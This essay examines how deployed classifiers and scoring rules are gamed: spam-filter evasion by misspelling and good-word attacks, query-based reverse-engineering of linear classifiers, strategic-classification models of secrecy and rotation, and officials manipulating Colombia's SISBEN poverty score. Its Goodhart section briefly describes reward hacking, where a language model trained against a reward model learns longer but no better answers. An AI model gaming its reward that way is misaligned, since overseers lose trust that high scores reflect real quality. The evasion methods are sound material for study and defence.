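# Gaming of deployed classifiers and reward models, and whether secrecy or changing the criteria slows it

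## How scoring systems are gamed, and what can be hidden or changed

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, governments use them to decide which households qualify for aid, and some universities use them to flag essays that a machine may have written. Most compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and most learn how to compute that score from examples people have labelled. A reward model also produces a score. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

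Deployed classifiers and reward models both produce a score that stands in for something the operator cannot measure directly, such as whether a recipient wants a message or whether an answer is good. Anyone who learns what affects the score can try to change it without making the message more welcome or the answer better.

### A spam score in numbers

The scoring rules of the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin are public. Each rule has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the rules that match a message. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives 5.0 as the default total at which the filter marks a message as spam. In one old version, three exclamation marks in the subject line added about 1 point.

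An invented filter has the same threshold and only three features. The correctly spelled name of a drug adds 3.0 points, a link to an online shop adds 2.5, and each word typical of office mail ("agenda", "invoice") subtracts 0.4. A spammer wants to sell the drug through the link.

| Version of the message | Drug name | Shop link | Office words | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
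| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.5 | Blocked |
| Two office words added | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 4.7 | Delivered |
| Drug name written "vi@gra" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Delivered |
| Link removed | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | Delivered, but sells nothing |

The second and third versions still sell the drug, and both tricks come from real spam. The score is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands for another one, here the recipient's wish not to see the message. Gaming means improving one's score without improving the quality behind it. Writing "vi@gra" is an exploit because it works on the next million messages as well as on this one. If the operator responds with a patch, such as a rule that gives "vi@gra" 3.0 points, the message's score returns to 5.5.

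The features also differ in manipulation cost, meaning how much the scored party gives up by changing them. The sender gives up nothing by changing two office words, but removing the link would defeat the purpose of the message. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) make the same observation in *Strategic Classification* about spam that carries a malicious link.

Patches can also block legitimate email. Suppose the operator stops the office-word trick by setting the weight for those words to zero. A pharmacy's order confirmation with a drug name, a shop link and three office words, which used to score 4.3 and get delivered, now scores 5.5 and is filtered out.

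### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

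When spammers exploit a word that a learned spam filter associates with legitimate mail, the word becomes less useful for detecting spam. In a naive Bayes filter, a common type, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word found in 2% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail has a weight of ln(0.02/0.08), or about −1.39, so adding it to a message lowers the spam score substantially. Once spammers have put the word into 8% of their messages, its correct weight is ln(1), or zero, because it no longer distinguishes spam from legitimate mail.

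El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind the law. The measure may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Hard optimisation may push the measure into a range where the correlation no longer holds. The measure and the goal may share a cause, so that changing one does not affect the other. Or somebody may manipulate the measure on purpose.

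An example from Hardt and colleagues combines the last two. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books as a predictor, but parents who found out could fill an attic with books nobody reads. In reward models the same thing can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm keeps whatever scores well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model might learn to favor longer answers because informative answers tend to be longer. Training against that model would then produce longer answers that are no better, which researchers call reward hacking.

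### How the criteria become known

The operator may publish the criteria, somebody may leak them, or the scored party may work them out. Publication and leaks both count as disclosure, and regulation sometimes requires publication.

Publishing criteria does not guarantee that anyone pays attention to them. A contributor to the Apache SpamAssassin wiki reports that a rule posted on a public mailing list becomes nearly useless within a week, while the same kind of rule keeps working in files that anyone can download. The contributor finds this odd and offers no data. If the report is right, gaming depends on whether the criteria reach the people who would use them, and public availability is a poor guide to whether they do.

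Keeping a scoring system secret does not prevent people from inferring how it works either. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes spam that began to include snippets of random text. According to the manual of a program for sending spam, its makers had added this feature to beat a secret system at AOL, which was similar to open-source filters that recognise a mass mailing by a fingerprint (a "hash") of its content. Until they read the manual, SpamAssassin's developers had assumed that the text was meant to defeat the open-source filters.

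The best measurements of inference on a spam filter come from Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Both add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter learns them by a different method and made fewer errors. Lowd and Meek then attacked both filters to measure how many words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

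An attacker with feedback from the filter starts from a legitimate message and changes it towards a spam message one word at a time, submitting each version, until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words one by one to this message, which is only just spam, and any word that gets it delivered is a "good" word. A longer version of the search ranks the good words and keeps the strongest. Without feedback, the attacker can only guess, and the best guess was words that are common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam.

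| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries used) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries used) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A query here is one test message that returns an answer. So an attacker who knew nothing specific about either filter could still beat it with a longer message. The zero-query figures somewhat overstate what such an attacker could do, because they come from the best of four sources of English text, chosen with hindsight. Someone without feedback would not have known which word list to use, and the list that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against the maximum entropy filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since so much spam already contained them.

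A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, gives efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which include both filters. The weights of a simple classifier are hard to keep secret from an attacker who can query it freely, though more complicated classifiers may resist longer.

### What a defender can hide

"Keeping the algorithm secret" can mean hiding the features (which properties count), the weights (how much each counts), the individual decision (whether a given message got through) or the timing of the response (when the operator acts on what it has found). Hiding some of these protects better than hiding others.

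Features are hard to hide for long. Researchers who test classifiers usually assume that the attacker knows the features and the learning method because, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) argues, security that depends on keeping so much secret may not be practical. Hiding how much each feature counts is more promising. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes training the classifier without a few informative features. An attacker who probes the classifier then concludes that those features don't matter and imitates legitimate data only in part. The drawback is that the defender makes decisions without using all the information it has.

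Hiding the decision undermines Lowd and Meek's search method, which needs a true answer to every query. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe one way to do this, which is to let a suspected phishing account continue to see its own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. An attacker can get around this by using a second account to check what arrives, so the operator has to deceive that account as well.

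Delaying enforcement makes it harder for spammers to work out what gave them away. If an operator waits a week and then closes a batch of accounts at once, the spammer learns that something in that week's messages was wrong, but not which message or which word. Meanwhile, the week's spam has reached its readers, and for a fast-spreading attack that may be far too much harm to accept.

### What a defender can change

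Rotation means changing the criteria. Operators do this by retraining the classifier on a schedule, varying its behaviour at random, or patching it after they find an exploit.

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their strongest attack had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on data that included 5,000 messages from the period of the attack, with the spam among them doctored in the same way. Both filters went back to blocking as much spam as before, to within 1.4%. But the experiment did not let the attacker search for new words against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

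They considered randomness a weaker defense. If a filter gives a wrong answer some fixed fraction of the time, an attacker can still succeed by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The attack takes more queries, but the filter also makes more mistakes on legitimate mail.

Patching is the most targeted of the three but, as with the pharmacy's order confirmation, it can remove useful information along with the exploit. SpamAssassin's advice is to check a rule against past mail before raising its score. A rule that matches 300 spam messages and 3 legitimate ones is a good candidate. But that ratio is measured on past mail, and spammers can change it.

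### Why Kerckhoffs's principle carries over only in part

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version used in computer security, which is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and everything else should be considered public knowledge.

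Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a well-built design can make attacks harder, since the attacker must first work out what the design is. They object to relying on secrecy and to losing the chance for outsiders to look for flaws. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) makes a similar argument about learned classifiers, that a closed design makes attacks harder but an attacker who adapts still gets around it.

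Applying the principle to a scoring system, though, requires something to serve as the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. A cryptographic key meets both conditions. Users whose key leaks can generate another that works equally well, because a key is an arbitrary number that only has to be unknown. Fresh randomness in a classifier's decisions also meets both conditions.

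A good predictor of quality usually fails the first condition. The number of books in a home was useful to the admissions office because it correlated with success at school, and the supply of equally good substitutes is limited. When a predictor leaks, the operator can keep it and accept the gaming, or drop it and decide with worse information. The weights of a linear filter fail the second condition as well, as Lowd and Meek's queries show.

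Kerckhoffs's warning against depending on secrecy seems to apply to scoring systems, but his remedy of publishing the design does not. Publishing a cipher helps its designers because outsiders find flaws that the designers can then fix, whereas publishing a scoring rule may expose a flaw that nobody can fix, which is that it measures a proxy rather than the quality itself. Hardt and colleagues want classifiers that work when fully public, but they allow that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

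### What "slower" would have to mean

People who defend secrecy or rotation usually claim that it slows gaming, and rarely that it stops it. There are three times to measure. The first is the time from when the criteria take effect to the first working exploit. The second is the time that exploit takes to spread from whoever found it to some stated share of the people being scored. The third is the time from a patch until gaming returns to its earlier level.

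Stein and colleagues similarly describe the contest at Facebook as a cycle of four phases: attack, detect, defence and mutate. The attacker has the advantage in the first two phases and the defender in the last two, so the defender tries to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two. Time to recovery after a patch is roughly the length of the last two phases.

Little of the evidence above is in units of time. Lowd and Meek count words and queries, and converting queries into days requires assuming how fast the attacker can send them. At 1,000 test messages a day, the search for the strongest words against naive Bayes would take 62 days and the quick search about 3. But an attacker can run much of the search in parallel, so a limit on each account does little against someone with a hundred accounts. The number of queries worth sending also depends on how many messages the attacker can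 get through. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 mailboxes.

Interpreting any of the three times also requires comparing the same system with open and hidden criteria, or with and without rotation. If a secret filter goes a year without being gamed, the reason may be its secrecy, or it may be that nobody had much reason to attack it. The start of gaming is also hard to date because a successful exploit looks like ordinary mail until somebody notices it. An operator's logs show when the operator first caught an exploit, which may be long after the first one worked.

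## What formal models predict about secrecy and rotation

A formal model can compare the same system with its criteria hidden and published, because the modeller decides what the people being scored know. The modeller must also assume how they respond to that knowledge, and most of the results below depend on that assumption.

### A published rule with a shifted threshold

The basic model is strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues set out as a game with two moves. First the operator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Then each person, who knows the rule, decides whether to change any of their features, at a cost that both sides know. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person facing rejection will change only if the lowest cost of gaining acceptance is less than 2. The operator wants to accept the people who deserved it before anyone changed anything,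 so the model counts every change as gaming and has no way to represent honest improvement.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the 40 who score above 60 would repay a loan. Applicants can pay to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and each will pay for any increase of less than 20 points that gets them the loan. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who started above 40 reaches it, so the lender accepts 20 bad borrowers along with the 40 good ones. If it publishes a threshold of 80, only the applicants who started above 60 reach it, and they are exactly the ones who would repay.

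The 20 good borrowers with scores between 60 and 80 now have to spend an average of 1 each on points they would not have needed if nobody gamed.

The right adjustment is less obvious when there are several features. Suppose each feature has its own cost per unit of change, and some cost nothing to change. Hardt and colleagues prove that the lender loses nothing by weighting each feature according to its cost, since applicants will set the free ones to whatever the rule rewards. How well the features predict repayment matters only for placing the threshold. The proof covers separable costs, where moving from one state to another costs the difference between two prices. For costs in general, they show that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

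Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half the reviews were spam. They set by hand how hard each feature was for a spammer to change, making the number of links ten times as hard to change as the number of words, for equally large changes. They then calculated how a spammer would respond to each classifier. Their rule beat a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when there was only a little gaming and the difficulty estimates were wrong. That is encouraging, but they didn't test how real spammers would respond, and they call their difficulty figures "rather arbitrary".

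### The price of opacity

The shifted threshold works only if applicants know where it is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a firm that shifts its threshold to account for gaming but keeps the rule secret, so applicants must guess it from decisions they have seen. They define the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

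For the invented lender, the outcomes are as follows.

| Actual threshold | What applicants believe | Accepted | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Nothing, so nobody changes | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | It is 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | It is 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | It is 75 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | It is 85 | 35 | 0 | 5 |

When applicants believe the threshold is 75 instead of 80, those who start between 55 and 75 move up to exactly 75 and still fail. Those between 75 and 80 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The price of opacity is 20 percentage points, although the guess is wrong about only 5% of applicants. A guess of 85 does less damage because it deters only the good borrowers between 60 and 65, who decide that reaching 85 isn't worth it.

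Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever having to guess a secret rule changes an applicant's outcome, it changes it from acceptance to rejection. Some of those applicants are unqualified, so rejecting them corrects a mistake, but these corrections can't outnumber the published rule's mistakes. Secrecy therefore increases the firm's errors if the share of applicants whose outcome changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, if the published rule is wrong about 4% of applicants and guessing changes the outcome for 10%, at most 4 points of that are corrections and at least 6 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points. Secrecy can also reduce errors, as it did in one simulation of a population made up of two overlapping groups, however many decisions the applicants had seen.

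In the first row of the table, a lender that keeps an unshifted threshold of 60 secret makes no mistakes, as long as applicants know nothing about it and leave their scores alone. If the threshold leaks, the lender accepts 20 bad borrowers. A positive price of opacity therefore shows that a firm shouldn't prepare for fully informed applicants and then keep them uninformed, but it doesn't show that secrecy fails. Ghalme and colleagues add that the firm could learn a good rule if it knew how applicants would guess, but a firm that hides its rule usually won't know that.

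In their experiments on a synthetic population with a single feature, secrecy added about 50 points of error when each applicant had seen only a few decisions. The added error levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 decisions, even though the applicants' guesses were by then nearly right. In a repeat with one feature, it was about 35 points in half of the runs and zero in the other half. That fits the table, where a guess slightly below the threshold makes everyone who moves fall short and a guess slightly above it does little harm.

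They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096, far more than most borrowers would ever see. When applicants had seen few decisions, the rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. One borrower in the simulation would have been approved on her true features, but she changed them because nearly everyone she knew on the site had been turned down, and the rule then rejected her.

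These applicants are simulated too, and they move exactly to where they think the boundary is, which real people might not do. An applicant who guessed 75 but aimed for 80 would have got the loan, so secrecy probably adds much less error when people leave a margin. The labels were also Prosper's own credit grades, so the errors are disagreements with Prosper's judgement, which may differ from whether the borrower repaid.

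### When uncertain rewards work better

An economic model gives a result more favourable to secrecy, in a setting where people respond to the rule by doing useful work. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants effort on two tasks and an employee who alone knows which task is easier. An employee who knows how each task pays puts most of their effort into the easier one.

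Suppose a caretaker has ten hours to divide between two buildings, and the owner pays £10 an hour for either. The north building is a little less work, so the caretaker spends all ten hours there. The owner then announces that a coin toss, made after the work is done, will decide which building pays £20 an hour and which pays nothing. Ten hours in the north building would earn either £200 or nothing, while five hours in each would earn £100 for certain. The average pay is the same, so a caretaker who dislikes risk will split the time more evenly.

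The drawback is the risk to the caretaker. One who still spends six hours in the north building and four in the south earns £120 or £80 depending on the coin, and may want higher pay to accept that uncertainty. In a working version of the paper, Meyer, Ederer and Holden compare such schemes with menus of contracts whose rates are known, and find that the opaque schemes produce more balanced effort but more risk per unit of total effort. Ederer and colleagues nevertheless identify environments in which opaque schemes work better than transparent ones and even eliminate the employer's entire loss from not knowing which task is easier.

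This secrecy differs from the lender's because the caretaker can know the whole scheme except the result of the toss, and watching earlier tosses doesn't help to predict the next one. The result works like the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle. But tossing a coin works only on people who mind the risk. A caretaker who cared only about average pay would still spend all ten hours in the north building. Spammers with millions of messages are in much the same position if the filter draws new weights for each message, because good and bad draws average out.

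### Randomised classifiers

The same idea applies to the lender's decision. Instead of using a fixed threshold of 80, the lender announces that it will toss a coin to choose between 70 and 90 after applicants have fixed their features. Reaching 70 now gives only an even chance of acceptance, which is worth 1, so an applicant will raise their score by at most 10 points to get it. Applicants between 60 and 70 move up to 70, those between 70 and 80 stay where they are, and those between 80 and 90 move up to 90, where acceptance is certain.

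No bad borrower gets through, and total spending on gaming falls by half, from 20 to 10. But the 20 good borrowers who started between 60 and 80 now have an even chance of approval, so the lender turns away 10 of them on average, whereas the fixed threshold made no mistakes. In this example, randomising saves applicants some wasted effort but makes the lender less accurate. It might do better where people differ in how easily they can game, since no single shift in the threshold suits everybody.

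Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object to randomised rules on principle. They accept that such a rule may be harder to manipulate, but argue that it defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is letting people know how an institution evaluates them.

### Learning a hidden rule from its answers

The borrowers in the Prosper experiment learned from the decisions they happened to see. People who can choose what to submit learn much faster. If the lender doesn't limit applications, an applicant can find a threshold between 0 and 100 to within a point in seven tries, because each answer can halve the remaining range.

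A linear rule with several features takes only a little longer to work out. An applicant can start with an application that the rule rejects, raise one feature until the rule accepts it, then reset that feature and do the same with the next. A feature that needs a smaller increase has a greater weight. Ten answers per feature make each measurement accurate to about a thousandth of the feature's range, so an applicant could learn the weights of a rule with six features, as in the Prosper experiment, from about 60 applications. This assumes that each feature can change the decision by itself. Lowd and Meek's similar search took thousands of queries because a spam filter has a weight for every word.

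Most people apply for a loan once or twice and can't run such a search, but they can pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a project that collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit score. Entrants in machine-learning contests can also learn about a hidden test from their leaderboard scores. How well secrecy protects a simple rule therefore depends mostly on how many answers one party can collect and how freely it can choose the questions.

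### Retraining that never catches up

Björkegren and colleagues describe the usual industry approach as keeping the rule secret and updating it periodically. In their simulation of the updating, a policymaker pays each person according to three measured behaviours. The first is by far the best predictor of the right payment but also the easiest to change, and people who score high on it respond to incentives ten times as strongly as other people do.

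The policymaker starts with ordinary regression, lets everyone respond, retrains on all the data so far, and repeats. The table gives the average squared error. A policymaker who ignored behaviour and paid everyone the same would have an error of about 10, given the simulation's settings.

| Rule | Error if nobody responds | Error after people respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
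| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 9.2 | 1.94 |

The first two rules do far worse than paying everyone the same, and the third only slightly better. Later rules have modest errors, but the last improvements take a very long time. With monthly retraining, 100 rounds would take more than eight years. If the policymaker retrains only on the latest round, the process never settles and keeps alternating between rules that put a high and a low weight on the first behaviour.

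Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how standard methods can fail, and it depends on people differing in how strongly they respond. If everyone could game equally well, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and the predictions would be as good as before. Their own method, which estimates the costs of gaming in advance, also depends on getting those costs roughly right. When the costs were set at double their true values and the interactions between behaviours were ignored, its error was 10.8, about as bad as paying everyone the same. Two rounds of retraining then reduced the error to 2.5, so even a poor estimate was a useful starting point because it avoided the two disastrous rounds.

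A more important limit of the simulation as evidence about rotation is that everyone in it knows each new rule and responds to it fully before the next one arrives. The simulation therefore tests changing the criteria without hiding them, whereas companies that retrain in secret count on a delay before anyone works out the new rule.

### How much a delay is worth

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration and not as a published model, shows how much such a delay can achieve. Suppose the criteria change every P days, it takes D days to find a new exploit (with D less than P), and a share s of exploits survives each change. Surviving exploits work for the whole period, and the others have to be replaced, which leaves the system free of them for D days. The share of time during which gaming succeeds is then

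s + (1 − s)(1 − D/P).

When the criteria change every 30 days and a new exploit takes 10 days to find, people gaming the system have a working exploit 67% of the time if no exploits survive a change and 83% of the time if half do. More frequent changes reduce this share, but by less than one might hope.

| Days between changes (D = 10) | No exploits survive | Half survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 67% | 83% |
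| 15 | 33% | 67% |
| 11 | 9% | 55% |

The result never falls below s, however often the operator changes the criteria. If most exploits survive each change, the operator would gain more from making larger changes than from making more frequent ones. If people learn each new rule at once, as in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, D is zero and gaming succeeds all the time, whatever the schedule.

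The formula can overstate the benefit of rotation. It treats D as fixed, although people who have beaten ten versions of a filter may need less time to beat the eleventh. It also leaves out the accuracy an operator loses by dropping a good predictor. And s may be high when an operator has only a few good criteria and has to return to old ones. The policymaker who retrained on only the latest round returned to old criteria, and anyone who had kept the old trick could have used it again two rounds later.

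### Is gaming as easy as defenders of secrecy claim?

All of these models assume that people can change what the rule measures. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that people often can't. They criticize institutions that cite gaming as a blanket reason for secrecy. The US tax authority, for example, hides both the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit and the resulting scores. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that some institutions exaggerate the danger to avoid accountability. They also don't count a change as harmful gaming if it makes the person more deserving, as when a borrower starts paying bills on time to improve a credit score.

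They set three conditions for gaming. First, the rule must use proxies that are only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. Second, people must be able to exploit this by changing their features. Third, those people must understand how the rule combines the features well enough to change the right ones together.

The first condition is a poor guide if "loosely connected" means a weak correlation in past data. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the behaviour that predicted best was also the easiest to game. Cofone and Strandburg allow for such exceptions. For example, a gang's meeting place may be a very good sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it. They expect these cases to be unusual, because a strong correlation normally has an underlying reason that makes it hard to fake. That may be true of college grades, though it wasn't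 true of books in the home.

The second condition holds up best. An applicant can't become taller on learning that an employer prefers tall people, and in the model of Hardt and colleagues, nobody changes their features if the cost is too high. But people can sometimes misreport a trait instead of changing it. Cofone and Strandburg think this matters little, because decision-makers can use verified data from third parties. Governments that hand out aid in poor countries often have no such data. Björkegren and colleagues, who tested the effects of disclosure in a field experiment in Kenya, cite a 2018 study by Banerjee and others in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer.

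The third condition seems too strong. Lowd and Meek's attackers beat both spam filters without understanding how either combined its features. Complexity is a better defence where each person gets one decision and mistakes have serious consequences. After the simulated Prosper borrowers had each seen 128 decisions, some changed their features in the right direction and others in directions that looked arbitrary.

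Cofone and Strandburg recommend a compromise in which lenders publish the list of features and withhold the weights. They believe that banks and credit bureaus already do this successfully, though they give no measurements. Publishing the list allows outsiders to object to a feature that should not be there, and it probably does little to help a borrower who applies only once game the model. But it spares somebody who can submit 60 test applications the hardest part of the search for a way to game it.

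## Colombia's poverty score before and after officials learned the formula

Since 1994 Colombia has used a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who can apply for social programmes. An interviewer asks a family about its home, schooling, work and income, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Under the first version, which ran until 2003, urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, but each municipality scheduled and conducted its own interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

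In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, the economists Camacho and Conover (2010) compared scores from before and after that disclosure. Their data cover about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population, and include the interview answers as well as the final scores. They left out people in better-off neighbourhoods, where interviewers went only on request.

### How the formula adds up

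The formula awards points for 14 items. Camacho and Conover list the items and their weights in an appendix to the published article. As an example, a hypothetical family of two parents and two young children lives in a two-room house. The parents finished primary school and are self-employed without social security. The house has brick walls, a cement floor, a zinc roof with no ceiling, three basic appliances, piped water, a sewage connection and rubbish collection. Income per person is 40% of the minimum wage.

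| What the form records | Score | Eligible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 48.15 | No |
| Two appliances instead of three | 48.15 | No |
| A floor of unpolished wood | 47.36 | No |
| Income per person at 30% of the minimum wage | 46.80 | Yes |

Hiding an appliance doesn't lower a family's score, because the formula gives the same points for one, two or three appliances. Understating income slightly is enough, so someone who knows the weights can change only that and leave the family just below the eligibility cutoff.

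### The break at 47

If nobody interferes, families scoring 46 should be about as common as families scoring 48. A sudden drop in the number of families exactly at the threshold suggests that somebody has been moving families across it. Camacho and Conover graphed the share of each year's interviews at each score and estimated this drop in percentage points.

| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
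| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The first four figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The break appeared in the first full calendar year after officials received the formula, at about half its eventual peak size. It peaked three years later. Some of that growth may reflect changes in which municipalities were interviewing, since they interviewed at different times and most households were interviewed only once.

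Looking only for a break in the scores at 47 can also miss a lot of gaming. In one municipality, staff logged interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and every one of them scored 31, too far from 47 to add to the break. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their forms listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk had handled all the forms.

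Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month whose scores matched on all four parts of the formula (education, housing, demographics and utilities), then flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This picked out about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey. Of those picked out, 91% were interviewed after 1997, though those years make up six of the ten in the data.

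### Changing the answers

An official could lower a score by overwriting it or by changing the answers behind it. To tell which had happened, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The recalculated points matched the recorded ones for more than 99% of households on housing and utilities, and for 97.5% on education. The recalculated scores also had the same break at 47. So most of the gaming must have involved changing the answers before the program calculated the score.

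The manipulation was cruder in a few municipalities. Four recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the threshold. A score of zero is possible in theory but very unlikely, yet 14,354 families had one, most of them in eight municipalities.

The demographic part matched for only 89% of households, and most of the mismatches involved income. Clerks typed that year's minimum wage into the program, which then divided each family's income by it. In 720 municipalities, some families' points differed from what the correct wage would have given. Camacho and Conover leave open whether the clerks entered the wrong wage by accident. In 2010, Notas de Política, a policy bulletin from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, listed the wrong wages among the signs of manipulation, because entering a higher minimum wage makes every family look poorer. Entering a wage 20%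 too high would qualify the invented family for insurance without changing any of its answers.

### Other explanations for the break

Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had nothing to do with eligibility, and found no break in any of them. The 1993 survey is the best comparison for the early years because its questions were almost identical to SISBEN's. By 2003 the official scores were much lower than the survey's, and only the official distribution dropped suddenly at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession might have pushed many families below 47, but that should have shown up in the 2003 survey too.

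The formula doesn't create the break by itself either. There are about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and the number that lead to each score changes smoothly around the threshold. Municipalities getting better at finding poor people also doesn't explain it. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, apart from peaks around elections, and better targeting would lower scores generally without producing a break at one score.

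The break in the six months before a mayoral election was larger in places where the previous election had been closer. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness went with an increase of about 0.18 standard deviations in the break. Camacho and Conover found no such relationship in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. This pattern is consistent with mayors lowering scores to win votes for their party or a chosen successor, since they couldn't run for consecutive terms themselves. However, the main result rests on only 132 observations.

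In the working paper, Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Three million is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. Some of the people whose scores were changed may have been in real need, since the formula is only a proxy for poverty.

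### Did learning the formula cause the gaming?

In the abstract of their published article, Camacho and Conover (2011) say only that the break "coincided with" the release of the formula. They are right to be cautious, because residents were learning about the system in the same years. At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify. Some mayors seem to have used this, since the number of interviews jumped around elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Once voters understood that they needed a low score, a lowered score was worth more to them than before, so mayors would have had a stronger reason to cheat even without the pamphlet.

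No group of municipalities is known to have lacked the formula, so there is nothing to compare against. But the speed of the change suggests disclosure was the cause, because the break grew from almost nothing to 0.87 points in a year, while residents presumably found out gradually. Either cause could explain the later growth.

The break may also exaggerate how much dishonesty increased. Before 1998, an official who knew the threshold but not the weights could have recorded a family as poor on every question, which would have put its score far below 47 and added nothing to the break. Official scores were already somewhat lower than the survey's in 1997. Some of the break may therefore have come from officials who were already cheating and learned to do it more precisely. But cheating probably also increased, because the gap between the official scores and the survey's was much wider by 2003.

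It is also doubtful that the formula had been very secret. Municipal staff ran the program that calculated the scores, so in principle they could have entered invented answers and seen how the score changed, as Lowd and Meek's attackers did with spam filters. Testing each of the 14 items once would have given them a rough estimate of the weights. If any did this, they were too few to produce a visible break in the first four years. The pamphlet may have mattered mainly because it gave officials everywhere the formula at about the same time. If the SpamAssassin contributor's story about rules posted on a mailing list is right, it has the same explanation.

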